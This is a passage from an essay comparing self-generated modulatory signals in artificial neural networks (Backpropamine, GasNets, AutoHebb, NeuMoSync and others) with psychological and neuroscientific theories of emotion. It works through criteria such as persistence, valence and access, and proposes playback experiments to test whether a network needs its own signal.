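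Fellous also acknowledged weaknesses in the idea. Some modulation has nothing to do with emotion, as when the sight of water makes a thirsty animal thirstier. The patterns of modulation might also be too variable and widespread to distinguish one emotional state from another. In 1999 Fellous had no evidence that the patterns could do this, and in 2004 still called it an open question whether any set of neuromodulatory effects is common to all emotions.

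### Signals that set a mode

Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) arrived at a similar kind of signal in *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Emotions* by considering how a mind with many goals could coordinate itself. They assume that the mind consists of many partly independent processors, each with its own goal. Some signals between processors have an internal structure that gives them content, such as a request for a particular action or a description of an object. Emotion signals have no such content, and Oatley and Johnson-Laird write that "like hormones, they function purely causally". Emotion signals spread through the whole system, switch some processors on and others off, and hold the system in a particular mode.

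In their example, a person watching television alone in the house hears a door open. Fright interrupts the viewing and prepares the whole system for escape, then keeps it watchful for some time. The person does not first have to reason about who might be at the door, which could take too long.

The theory has five basic modes. A mode starts when a person's evaluation of how a plan is going changes, whether or not the evaluation is conscious.

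| Emotion | What has happened | What the mode prepares for |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | Steps of the plan are succeeding | Continuing, with small changes |
| Sadness | A major plan has failed or a goal is lost | Doing nothing, or finding a new plan |
| Anxiety | Something threatens the person's safety | Stopping, watching closely or escaping |
| Anger | Something is blocking the plan | Trying harder or attacking |
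| Disgust | Something tastes or seems foul | Rejecting it or withdrawing |

An emotion is more intense when more of the system is in that emotion's mode. Each mode tends to suppress the others, although a person can waver between two.

Oatley and Johnson-Laird say that these signals denote nothing, while Fellous says that emotions communicate simplified information. These views are closer than they sound, because a signal that selects one of five modes can distinguish five kinds of circumstance but can't specify details, such as whether a threat is a burglar or a bear. Both theories need other signals to supply those details. Similarly, in Miconi and Kay's relational network, the modulatory signal controlled learning, while the activity of the units determined which items would move.

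Under this theory, a broadcast signal is limited evidence of emotion for two reasons. First, a signal can put a whole system into a mode that is not emotional, since the mind also has modes such as careful planning and daydreaming. Second, an emotion mode is necessary for a full emotion but not sufficient, because by itself it only prepares the system for action. In adults, a full emotion typically also includes a conscious evaluation of what has happened, which gives the mode a meaning.

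The theory also includes little about learning. A mode immediately changes which goals take priority and which actions are available. A number that alters only the plasticity of connections would have neither effect immediately.

### What modulation may leave out

According to *Emotion in Nonverbal Communication*, appraisal theories hold that an emotion arises from particular features of a situation and from how the animal appraises them. The same loud bang might frighten someone who takes it for a gunshot and please someone who has been waiting for fireworks. Both reactions could include a general rise in alertness, so the difference has to come from what the bang means for the person's safety and plans.

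This need not rule out modulation. Oatley and Johnson-Laird's theory includes an appraisal, since a change in the evaluation of a plan triggers each mode. The psychologists Nico Frijda and W. Gerrod Parrott also combine appraisal with a change in the animal's state. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* explains that their "ur-emotions", or basic emotional processes, consist of appraisals, attitudes of liking or disliking, and readiness for action.

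In an artificial network, the appraisal may reflect the researcher's concerns rather than the network's own. If a program sends a network −1 after every wrong answer, the researcher has already decided that wrong answers are bad. The network does more of the appraisal itself if it has to infer from the situation how its prospects have changed, for instance by detecting that a route it relied on is blocked. Training would still have given the network its goal, much as evolution gave animals many of their goals.

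The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett raises a different objection. She denies that particular emotions have fixed chemical signatures. In her view, "fear" covers many different episodes, which need not share a chemical pattern. *Piecing together the puzzle of emotional consciousness* describes a related position held by cognitive theorists of emotion, who accept that animals react to threats and rewards but doubt that these reactions cause emotions reliably and specifically.

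Barrett's objection counts against interpreting a network's signal as joy just because its designers named it after dopamine. It is less clear how far the objection counts against Fellous, who never tied an emotion to a single chemical and expects the patterns to differ somewhat between individuals. But Fellous also expects the patterns for fear to have enough in common that people can recognise and label them. Measuring many types of receptor during many episodes of fear and anger could in principle test whether the fear patterns are that similar. According to Fellous, methods for selectively manipulating these patterns were still too crude in 2004.

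The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux and the philosopher Richard Brown reserve the word "emotion" for conscious experience. In their 2017 theory, circuits that detect and respond to threats work unconsciously. These circuits supply ingredients for fear, but fear arises only when a more general system represents those ingredients as part of what is happening to oneself. Closer To Truth's *LeDoux’s Higher-Order Theory of Emotional Consciousness* quotes their claim that "self-centered higher-order states are essential for emotional experiences".

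*Transcutaneous Auricular Vagus Nerve Stimulation to Improve Emotional State* illustrates LeDoux's 2021 version with a snake. A person can recognise the snake and know that snakes are dangerous without yet being afraid in LeDoux's sense. They become afraid when memories of their own life make the experience include themselves, and they grasp that the snake could hurt them.

This is partly a disagreement about words. Fellous calls conscious emotions "feelings" and treats them as a subclass of emotions, so a threat response that LeDoux would call non-conscious could still be an emotion for Fellous. The remaining, substantive question is how conscious feelings arise, which neither theory explains by a modulatory signal alone.

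In the higher-order theory, a higher-order state that is not itself conscious allows a person to experience a lower-level state. *The Four Realms of Existence. A New Theory of Being Human*, a critical discussion of LeDoux's work, raises a difficulty for this theory by asking why the second representation isn't just another part of ordinary thinking that happens to be about mental states. Engineers could easily give a network a second representation of its own state, so if that were enough for conscious emotion, a machine with conscious emotion might not be very hard to build. If it isn't enough, the theory's proponents need to explain what is missing.

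### Criteria that researchers can check

Researchers who study animals can't ask them how they feel, so they need criteria that they can measure. Anderson and Adolphs (2014), in *A Framework for Studying Emotions across Species*, proposed looking for general properties that emotional states share, whether the state is fear or anger and whether the animal is a human or a fly. They call these properties "emotion primitives". *Integrative Model of Human-Animal Interactions* lists four:

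- Persistence: the state tends to last longer than its trigger.
- Scalability, or intensity: the state can be weak or strong.
- Valence: the state is positive or negative.
- Generalization: the same state can occur in different contexts and have different triggers.

Researchers have measured persistence, scalability and generalization in flies' responses to a shadow passing overhead, a standard test because the shadow resembles an approaching predator. The Simons Foundation's *Rediscovering Emotion in the Brain* (2018) treats a switch from freezing to fleeing to fighting as a change in scale. The three properties distinguish the fly's state from a simple reflex, which would end with the stimulus. The result casts doubt on Oatley and Johnson-Laird's sharp contrast between mammals, which enter emotional modes, and insects, which respond to specific cues with fixed actions.

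These criteria don't settle whether a fly feels afraid. Anderson and Adolphs define emotion as an internal state of the central nervous system that produces physiological, behavioural, cognitive "(& subjective)" responses. According to *Animal emotion*, they put "subjective" in parentheses because they do not expect every animal to have subjective responses. *Animal emotion* also calls this kind of definition prescriptive, since the researchers choose which features of human emotion the word will cover. A network that met all four criteria would have a state with the same general form as an emotion, but that would not settle whether the network has experiences.

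The other theories add three criteria to these four.

| Criterion | What to look for in a network | Theories that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | The state continues after its trigger has gone | Anderson and Adolphs; Fellous; Oatley and Johnson-Laird |
| Scalability | Stronger and weaker versions have different effects | Anderson and Adolphs; Oatley and Johnson-Laird |
| Valence | The state differs consistently between good and bad outcomes | Anderson and Adolphs; Oatley and Johnson-Laird |
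| Generalization | Different triggers lead to the same state, in more than one setting | Anderson and Adolphs |
| Breadth of effect | Perception, memory, learning and action change together | Fellous; Oatley and Johnson-Laird |
| Evaluation | The state depends on how events affect the agent's goals | Appraisal theories; Oatley and Johnson-Laird |
| Access to one's own state | The system represents itself as being in the state | LeDoux and Brown, for any emotion; Oatley and Johnson-Laird, for complex ones |

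Doya's four settings have some breadth because together they affect both learning and the choice of actions, though Doya does not set out criteria for emotion.

A few of these criteria are easy to misapply, including persistence, which requires the state itself to last, not just its after-effects. A brief signal can change a weight permanently, but this leaves the network with a lasting memory of the event rather than a lasting mood. To test for persistence, a researcher could remove the trigger and measure how long the signal takes to return to its usual level.

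A state has valence if it differs reliably between outcomes that are good and bad for the agent, and if that difference has suitable effects, such as approach after good outcomes and avoidance after bad ones. A plus or minus sign is not enough, since a negative M in Backpropamine can accompany success as easily as failure.

How broadly a signal modulates a network depends on what it changes as well as how far it travels. If a number sent to every connection alters only plasticity, it doesn't directly change perception or action. The gas in a GasNet reaches only nearby units, but it changes their responses immediately.

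Access is the hardest to test. If a network received its own modulatory signal as an extra input, its other units would have information about that signal. LeDoux and Brown would also require the network to represent the signal as its own condition, in some model of itself. Oatley and Johnson-Laird also think that complex emotions such as low self-esteem need a model of the self, though a child can be anxious or sad without one. For Fellous, guilt and shame require the ability to evaluate one's own states, but fear does not.

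### A network with an emotional tag

In *One-time learning and reverse salience signals with a Salience Affected Neural Network*, Remmelzwaal, Ellis and Tapson (2019) built an explicit link to emotion into a network. They wanted to model how people can remember an emotional event after a single exposure. They describe their salience signal as a one-dimensional version of affect, positive or negative, that reaches the whole network as neuromodulators reach much of the cortex.

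The network recognises handwritten digits. It has 49 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs, one for each digit. The researchers first trained it in the ordinary way on 1,000 images, after which it classified 77.6% of 1,000 test images correctly. They then showed it one image together with a salience signal S, a number they chose, and repeated the experiment for each image in the training set.

The signal has two effects. It gives every unit a salience value of its own, which changes how the unit responds to later input:

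new salience = old salience + (1 − old salience) × activity × S × rate

It also strengthens the network's connections:

new weight = old weight × (1 + α × |S × activity of receiving unit|)

where α is a constant. With α = 0.1, S = 1 and an activity of 0.8, a weight of 0.5 grows to 0.54. The vertical bars mean that the formula ignores the sign of S, so an S of −1 also raises the weight to 0.54. Good and bad events therefore have the same effect on the weights, and only the salience values of the units record the difference. The rule isn't Hebbian either, because it leaves out the activity of the sending unit.

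The stored salience lets the network signal later when it meets a significant image. This reverse salience signal is the sum of each unit's salience multiplied by its current activity. For example, if two units start with a salience of 0, S and the rate are both 1, and the units' activities are 0.8 and 0.1 when the salience signal arrives, their saliences become 0.8 and 0.1. Showing the same image again gives a reverse signal of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.65, ignoring any change in the units' responses. An image that produces activities of 0.1 and 0.8 gives only 0.16. In the experiment, the tagged image produced the strongest reverse signal, and similar images, mostly of the same digit, also produced strong ones.

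With both effects combined, average accuracy rose from 77.6% to 80.1%. The researchers estimate that ordinary training would have needed another 38 passes through the 1,000 images to achieve the same gain. Average confidence in the tagged image rose from 90.4% to 96.0%.

Both gains are weaker evidence for emotional memory than they seem. The researchers deliberately kept the starting accuracy low to leave room for improvement, while comparable networks can reach more than 98% on these digits. They also measured confidence as the network's highest output, which can rise even when the answer is wrong. The average gain in accuracy came from tagging each training image in turn, so the tag could help even when the image had no special significance. Strengthening the connections to active units may simply have sharpened the outputs of an undertrained network. Applying the same changes with activity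 from a scrambled image would test that.

The source of S matters more to the comparison with emotion than the scores do. Remmelzwaal and colleagues say that they modelled neither what leads to affect nor its effect on behaviour. A researcher assigned the original tag, much as the program supplied the reward signal in Miconi's evolved networks. The network can reproduce that tag when shown a similar image, but it doesn't evaluate whether the image is important. It therefore models how an emotional tag might be stored and recalled once something else has produced it.

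### Emotion representations in language models

Language models learn from text full of people's emotions, and researchers can find patterns of activity in them that correspond to concepts such as fear or joy. Strengthening such a pattern can change what a model writes. An ordinary transformer's weights are frozen while it runs, so the pattern can't control learning during that time. It affects activity, as in a GasNet, although the model can carry the effects forward through the text and its stored keys and values.

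A connection is more plausible in models with learned write gates. A gate in a Qwen or Kimi model depends on the current token's representation, which may include emotional content, so an emotion pattern could in principle change how strongly a layer writes to its fast weights. Researchers could test this by artificially strengthening the pattern and recording the gates' values. They would also have to determine whose emotion the pattern represents, since a model predicting a frightened character's next line needs to represent fear whether or not anything in the model is like being afraid.

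## Self-generated signals, schedules and emotion compared

The small language models in the Backpropamine experiments had two learning rates. The training program set one according to a schedule, and the network computed the other, the modulatory signal M, as it processed text. Both multiply weight changes, so the experiment allows a direct comparison between a schedule and a self-generated signal.

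### Two learning rates in one model

Miconi and colleagues trained each small model for 13 epochs, or passes through the text, starting with a learning rate of 1.0 and later shrinking it by a fixed factor. They chose the factor and the epoch at which the shrinking began by grid search, which means training a model with each combination of listed settings and keeping the best. They listed 16 factors, three starting epochs for the shrinking, four values of a third setting and five of a fourth, so a full grid has 960 combinations.

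Suppose the factor is 0.4 and the program applies it once per epoch from the sixth epoch on. The rate is 1.0 for five epochs, 0.4 in the sixth, 0.16 in the seventh and about 0.0007 in the last. The grid search makes this schedule depend on the results of completed training runs, but nothing that happens during a run can change it. If the model predicts a passage badly in the ninth epoch, the rate still follows the schedule, whereas M depends on the layer's activity one step earlier and can change from word to word.

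The scheduled rate scales changes to the fixed weights, the plasticity coefficients and the weights that produce M, while M scales changes to the plastic weights. The schedule ends with training, but the network keeps computing M for as long as it runs. The schedule also partly shapes M, because the weights that produce M were trained at the scheduled rate.

Partway through training the large language model, the program starts to average successive versions of the weights. In the original model by Merity and colleagues, this switch happened when results on held-out text stopped improving. Miconi and colleagues forced it after 45 epochs in every run, so it followed a fixed schedule instead of responding to the results.

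### Rates that respond to training

Many training programs adjust their step sizes as they go. Adam, an optimizer (a formula for turning gradients into weight changes) that Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced in 2014, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square. Leaving out a tiny constant, the size of each step is

step = learning rate × average gradient / √(average squared gradient)

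A weight whose gradient is always 0.1 and a weight whose gradient is always 10 both move by the learning rate at each step. If a weight's gradient keeps switching sign, the average gradient is near zero, so the weight hardly moves.

Adam also reacts to single events, and the reaction lasts. If the weight with gradients of 0.1 receives one gradient of 10, its average squared gradient jumps from 0.01 to about 0.11 with the usual settings. Once the disturbance to the average gradient has faded, the weight moves by only about 0.3 times the learning rate per step. After 700 more steps, it still moves by only about 0.4 times the learning rate.

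An ordinary optimizer responds to events and has a state that outlasts them, but nobody thinks of it as emotional. It keeps separate averages for each weight, with no shared state, and these averages affect only training. Responsiveness and persistence on their own are therefore weak evidence of an emotion-like state.

NeuroPlastic, the optimizer from Jiang and colleagues, combines a response to training with a warm-up. It computes one factor from the gradient alone and another from a weighted mix of gradient, activity and memory statistics. A warm-up gate between 0 and 1 helps set how far the final factor moves from the first towards the second. If the two factors are 1.2 and 0.8, a final factor that has moved halfway is 1.0. For a gradient-only comparison, Jiang and colleagues removed the activity and memory terms but kept the gradient-based factor. Both versions therefore respond to training,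 so the comparison can't show how much responding helps.

### Reward and confidence

Reward can serve directly as the modulatory factor, as it does in Miconi's evolved networks, but it differs from a learning rate in a way that isn't obvious from the formula. Miconi's rule multiplies the reward by a trace of random disturbances, so the changes cancel on average if the reward is constant. Adding 1 to every reward would therefore leave the average change the same, while doubling the learning rate would double it. The average change depends on how the reward varies with the disturbances, and a preset schedule could not reproduce that relationship. Miconi notes that this dependence also prevents the rule from doing plain Hebbian learning.

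The reward still comes ready-made from the program. A signal can instead depend on the network's own state through a formula that researchers wrote. Holca-Lamarre, Lücke and Obermayer (2017), in *Models of Acetylcholine and Dopamine Signals Differentially Improve Neural Representations*, built two such signals into a Hebbian network that recognises handwritten digits. One, named after acetylcholine, depends on confidence:

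signal = a / (1 + e^(b × (r − 1)))

where r is the network's average confidence for the digit it has just chosen, divided by its average confidence for all digits. The researchers found a and b by grid search. With made-up values of a = 2 and b = 10, a digit of average difficulty gives a signal of 1. A harder digit with r = 0.9 gives 1.46, and an easier one with r = 1.1 gives 0.54. The network learns more from what it finds difficult, and the signal needs no immediate feedback about whether the answer was right.

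The other signal, named after dopamine, depends on whether the network expected a reward and whether one came. The researchers added noise to the network's activity and counted a reward as expected only if the noise had left the answer unchanged. Each of the four combinations has its own constant, which they also found by search.

Both signals reach every neuron in the learning layer and change only the learning rate. Both improved recognition after plain Hebbian learning had stopped helping. The first led more neurons to represent the difficult digits, and the second tuned the neurons more closely to the ten classes. The researchers decided what each signal means, although its value depends on the network.

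### A factor that the experimenter sets

The methods described so far all alter learning. In *Neuromodulators generate multiple context-relevant behaviors in a recurrent neural network*, Tsuda, Pate and colleagues (2021) instead altered a network's behaviour directly with a single number, which they set themselves.

Their networks had 200 units and received either a short pulse or no pulse. Normally a network had to answer a pulse with 1 and no pulse with 0. When the experimenters multiplied all the weights between its units by 0.5, it had to answer a pulse with 0 and no pulse with −1. Ten separately trained networks learned both behaviours. The inputs and underlying weights were the same in both conditions, so only the factor of 0.5 could determine which behaviour a network produced.

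A uniform change can do this because a unit's activity is a curved function of its input, so halving all inputs doesn't halve all activities. With the function these networks use, halving the weights so that one unit's input goes from 4 to 2 lowers its activity from 0.98 to 0.88, but a unit whose input goes from −1 to −0.5 becomes more active, rising from 0.27 to 0.38. These changes then feed back through the network for the rest of the trial.

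Applying the factor to a tenth of the units was enough. One network could learn nine behaviours, each of which appeared when the experimenters scaled the weights of a different tenth of its units.

Tsuda and colleagues trained 29 networks with factors of 1 and 9, then tested values in between. The networks' response to a pulse shifted smoothly from one behaviour to the other, but the halfway point ranged from 2.1 to 6.5 across networks. A factor of 4 would take some networks past halfway but not others, even though all had trained on the same task. The researchers suggest that such differences may help explain why people respond so differently to psychiatric drugs.

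They also modelled hunger in fruit flies, where dopamine makes a starved fly respond to weaker sugar solutions. They trained networks to match fed flies at a factor of 1 and flies starved for two days at a factor of 5. At a factor of 3, which was not used in training, the networks responded much like flies starved for one day.

Unlike M in Backpropamine, this factor can change the response to the same stimulus immediately, take intermediate strengths with intermediate effects, and last for a whole trial. But nothing that happens to the network can change it. If the fly model had run out of sugar, the factor would have stayed at 1 until an experimenter changed it.

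### The systems side by side

The table compares the main systems on each criterion. "Lasts" refers to the signal itself, not to the weight changes it leaves behind. "Access" refers to whether the network receives information about the signal.

| System | Source | Reach | Responds to | Lasts | Valence | Acts on | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-rate schedule | Researcher's timetable | All trained weights | Nothing in the run | As the timetable says | None | Training | None |
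| Adam | Training program | Each weight separately | Gradients | Hundreds of steps | None | Training | None |
| Reward in Miconi's evolved networks | Environment | All plastic connections | Each answer | One trial | Built in | Plasticity | Error is an input |
| Velez and Clune's point sources | Environment | Nearby units | Each meal | One meal | Built in | Plasticity | Feedback is an input |
| Factor in Tsuda and colleagues | Experimenter | Whole network or a chosen part | Nothing | As long as the experimenter holds it | None | Responses | Indirect |
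| Confidence signal in Holca-Lamarre and colleagues | Network's confidence, through a fixed formula | One layer | Each image | One image | None | Plasticity | None |
| Soltoggio's modulatory neurons | Network | Neurons they connect to | Junctions and rewards | Step by step | Sign varies between networks | Plasticity | None |
| GasNets | Network | Nearby units | Activity or gas | Several steps | None | Responses | Gas can trigger units |
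| Backpropamine | Network | Whole network or one layer | Rewards or words | A few steps | Sign varies between runs | Plasticity | Indirect |
| Miconi and Kay's network | Network | Whole network | Each answer | One step | At step 4 only, with arbitrary sign | Plasticity | Indirect |
| AutoHebb | Control network | All plastic connections | Each answer | One trial | Follows mistakes in ranking | Plasticity | None |
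| Learned write gates | Network | One head | Each token | One token | None known | Memory and current output | Indirect |
| NeuMoSync | Controller | Each neuron separately | Inputs and task changes | Partly beyond one input | None known | Responses and learning | Indirect |
| An animal's emotional state | Brain | Many regions | Events that matter to the animal | Often longer than the event | Positive or negative | Perception, memory, learning and action | Disputed |

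In the table, a signal's source does not predict its effect. Backpropamine's network generates its own signal, which changes only plasticity, while Tsuda's factor comes from outside and changes behaviour immediately. A designer has to add self-generation and broad effects separately, and most work on self-generated signals has kept their effects narrow.

### What self-generation adds

A control signal can respond to events without being generated by the network, as reward and Adam both do. Self-generation widens the range of events the signal can respond to. An external reward can reflect only what the program measures, while a network that computes its own signal can use "any signal it can compute", according to Miconi and colleagues, who list reward predictions, surprise and saliency. A signal based on predicted rewards could react before any reward was lost, which is closer to the appraisal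 that several theories of emotion require.

Some of the systems do this to a small extent. For example, the signal in Soltoggio's maze networks could rise at junctions, and NeuMoSync's controller reacts to a change of task. AutoHebb's smallest ranking network, however, needed only a "right" or "wrong" signal.

Researchers also set the range of the learning rate. Duan and colleagues fixed its maximum in advance and found this to be a key setting. Chaudhary also fixed a maximum in advance.

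So a self-generated signal resembles emotional modulation more than a schedule does, both in its origin and in what can change it. The rest of the table shows less resemblance, most clearly for valence. The sign of M in Backpropamine is arbitrary, because M affects behaviour only through weights whose signs can also be reversed. A factor that scales activity directly, like Tsuda's, does not have an arbitrary direction, because a value of 0.5 weakens a network's connections and 2 strengthens them, whatever the signs of the coefficients. But a high value would then mean strong responses, which seems closer to arousal than to valence.

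A network's access to its control signal shows little about whether it represents that signal as its own condition. The networks with the fullest access are the ones whose signal comes from outside. Miconi's evolved network receives its error as an input, and the reward is that error with a minus sign. Backpropamine has no input for M, but M is computed from a weighted sum of unit activities that the recurrent units also receive, so another unit could compute much the same thing. Neither network represents the signal as its own condition. *Evolution of metamemory based on self-reference to own memory* uses modulatory neurons like Soltoggio's in networks evolved for a related ability, metamemory, which is knowledge about one's own memory. Such a network would monitor what it remembers, but it could do so without any information about its modulatory signal.

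### Whether changed weights count as persistence

Most of these signals last only a few steps. A defender of the comparison with emotion could reply that their effects persist in the weights. Miconi and Kay's network supports this reply best, because only its plastic weights carry information from one trial to the next. A mistake over D and E changes those weights for the rest of the episode.

The lasting effect there is a memory about particular items rather than a mood. A corrected rank for D has little bearing on two pictures the network has never seen, whereas a frightened animal startles even at noises unrelated to what frightened it.

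The plastic weights also help determine later values of the signal, which strengthens the reply. AutoHebb is the simplest example. Levine and colleagues prove that the plastic weights of the smallest ranking network eventually settle, whatever order the pairs arrive in, provided that some set of weights can answer every pair correctly and the learning rate is no more than 1 divided by the length of an item's code (0.01 for codes of 100 values). Each mistake moves the weights closer to a correct set, by an amount that depends on how large the wrong output was. Since the distance can't fall below zero, the corrections must shrink toward zero.

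In this network, the past changes the signal only through the weights. The signal drops only for pairs the network has learned, and it returns at full strength when the network gets a new pair wrong. Levine and colleagues say that this network regulates its learning "in a trivial way".

An experiment could test whether the plastic weights hold something like a mood or only a memory of particular items. A researcher would give one copy of a trained network a long run of successes and another a long run of failures, using false feedback if necessary, then clear everything except the plastic weights and show both copies the same unfamiliar items. If the signal differed consistently between the copies across many unrelated items, the weights would hold something that generalizes as a mood does. If it differed only for items from the earlier run, they would hold a memory. I expect only a memory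 in the relational networks, since nothing in their training rewarded treating new items differently after a run of failures. Training in an environment where failures tend to cluster might well produce something more like a mood.

### Whether several modulators would widen the effect

Animals have several neuromodulators, so a single number may not be enough to control plasticity. Miconi and colleagues list multiple signals, each with its own inputs and outputs, among the improvements Backpropamine needs.

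AutoHebb's second signal gives finer control over where learning happens, but it multiplies the same kind of weight change as the first. More signals of this kind would refine that control further, though they would still affect perception and action only after the weights had changed.

NeuMoSync has four signals per neuron, and here the effect is wider. The controller combines each current weight θ with a slowly averaged weight φ:

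effective weight = s × θ + c × φ

where s and c are two of the signals. A third sets how strongly the neuron passes on negative input, and the fourth adds a constant to its output. Take θ = 0.6, φ = 0.2 and an input of 1. With s = 1, c = 0 and no added constant, the output is 0.6. If the signals change to s = 0.2, c = 1 and a constant of −0.1, the output falls to 0.12 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.22, although no stored weight has moved. Learning slows down as well. A small change in θ now changes the effective weight by only a fifth as much, so the part of the gradient that reaches θ through this connection shrinks by the same proportion.

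One signal, s, therefore changes both the response and the learning, a combination most of the other systems lack. NeuMoSync also has some persistence, because its controller receives running averages of each neuron's past activity. In one experiment, Razavi Rohani and colleagues found that c stayed at zero until about epoch 300, then rose as accuracy dipped. The rise coincided with a recovery, but this doesn't show that it caused the recovery.

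There is no evidence that the signals reflect a common state. They differ from neuron to neuron, and some neurons rely heavily on the averaged weights while others barely use them. An emotional state, by contrast, coordinates many changes at once. To look for such a state, a researcher could record all the signals over many events and check whether a few underlying patterns account for most of their variation, and whether the same pattern returns after different kinds of setback.

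The number of modulators seems to matter less than their connections. Tsuda's single factor changes a whole repertoire of behaviour, while AutoHebb's two modulators change only plasticity. A closer model of emotional modulation might need only one signal, computed as in Backpropamine, that affects both activity and weight changes. Of the systems described here, the network of Bull and colleagues comes closest, since its simulated neuromodulators scale both.

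### Playing back a recorded signal

All of this assumes that the network benefits from the signal's response to events. A trained signal could vary a great deal and still be replaceable by a fixed schedule. To test this, a researcher can record the signal during one episode and play it back during another, in place of the signal that the network computes. The recording has the same values in the same order and reaches the same connections, so the only difference is that it no longer responds to current events. Psychologists use this design, called a yoked control, with animals. One animal receives the rewards or shocks that another animal's behaviour brought about.

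A second version plays back the signal's average at each step, taken over many episodes. This average is a schedule, so if the network performs as well with it, a schedule would have been enough.

In the earlier example from AutoHebb's smallest ranking program, C belongs above D, but the difference C − D starts at −0.04, so the program picks D. Each full correction multiplies the difference by −0.4. Suppose the same pair appears three times. The recording comes from an episode in which the first two trials, with other pairs, were mistakes and the third was correct. For the average, suppose on each trial half of all episodes have a mistake. Every trial then brings a half-strength correction, which multiplies the difference by 0.3.

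| C − D after | Own signal | Recording from another episode | Average course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Trial 1 | 0.016 | 0.016 | −0.012 |
| Trial 2 | 0.016 | −0.0064 | −0.0036 |
| Trial 3 | 0.016 | −0.0064 | −0.0011 |

In this case, no playback can replace the program's own signal. With its own signal, the program corrects the order once and then makes no further change. Playing back the recording applies a second correction, which reverses an answer that was already right. Playing back the average course shrinks the difference on every trial but never changes its sign, so the program keeps picking D.

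However, a rule outside the program that sent "0 if right, negative if wrong" would reproduce the first column exactly. If learning fails under playback, that shows it needs a signal tied to the current episode, but not that the network has to compute the signal itself. Testing that requires a third substitution, in which a simple rule based on feedback replaces the network's signal.

The results would probably differ between systems. In Miconi's evolved networks, a recorded reward would be unrelated to the current disturbances, so the average weight change would be zero and learning would fail. In Miconi and Kay's network, the average course should work at step 3 but not at step 4, where the signal depends on the answer. A schedule might well replace the signal that Duan and colleagues report. When their networks have to hold a memory over a delay, the learning rate quickly falls to 0, probably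 to protect the memory. If the delay always begins at the same step, the average course contains the same fall.

In a task with random blank steps, such as Backpropamine's cue task, a replayed recording could fail just because its pulses arrive a step or two early. The researcher could instead line up the recording with events, so that when a reward arrives in the new episode, the network receives the pulse that followed a reward in the old one. This would test whether the network needs to respond to the outcome itself or only to its timing.

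A trained network may also depend on a signal it could have been trained without, as the ANML experiments showed. Playback in a finished network should therefore be paired with a second experiment, in which the outer loop trains a new network whose signal is just a list of numbers, one for each step. If that network learned the task equally well, a schedule would be enough, even where playback had failed.

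The Backpropamine language experiment comes close to this second test, though it wasn't designed to. Running text has no fixed timing, so M should stay nearly flat on average. The unmodulated network's constant learning rates roughly match a flat schedule, so the modulated network's small lead suggests that word-to-word changes in M helped. Some of the lead could still come from better forgetting.

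No published study of these systems appears to have played back a recorded plasticity signal. *Brain-Like Replay Naturally Emerges in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports a similar test on another kind of signal, the information that passes between two parts of a network modelled on the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex. Replacing the signal from the hippocampal part with noise or zeros reduced the agent's reward, while replacing the signal in the other direction made no difference. Shuffling the order of the information did only a little harm, so its exact order mostly didn't matter.

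Among signals that affect learning, NeuMoSync's have had the closest test, in which learned constants worked poorly in place of the controller's output. But the constants did not vary over time, and removing the controller also removed between 5% and 8% of the system's parameters. Replaying the controller's signals from a different task would keep both the variation over time and the parameters, and remove only the response to the current task.
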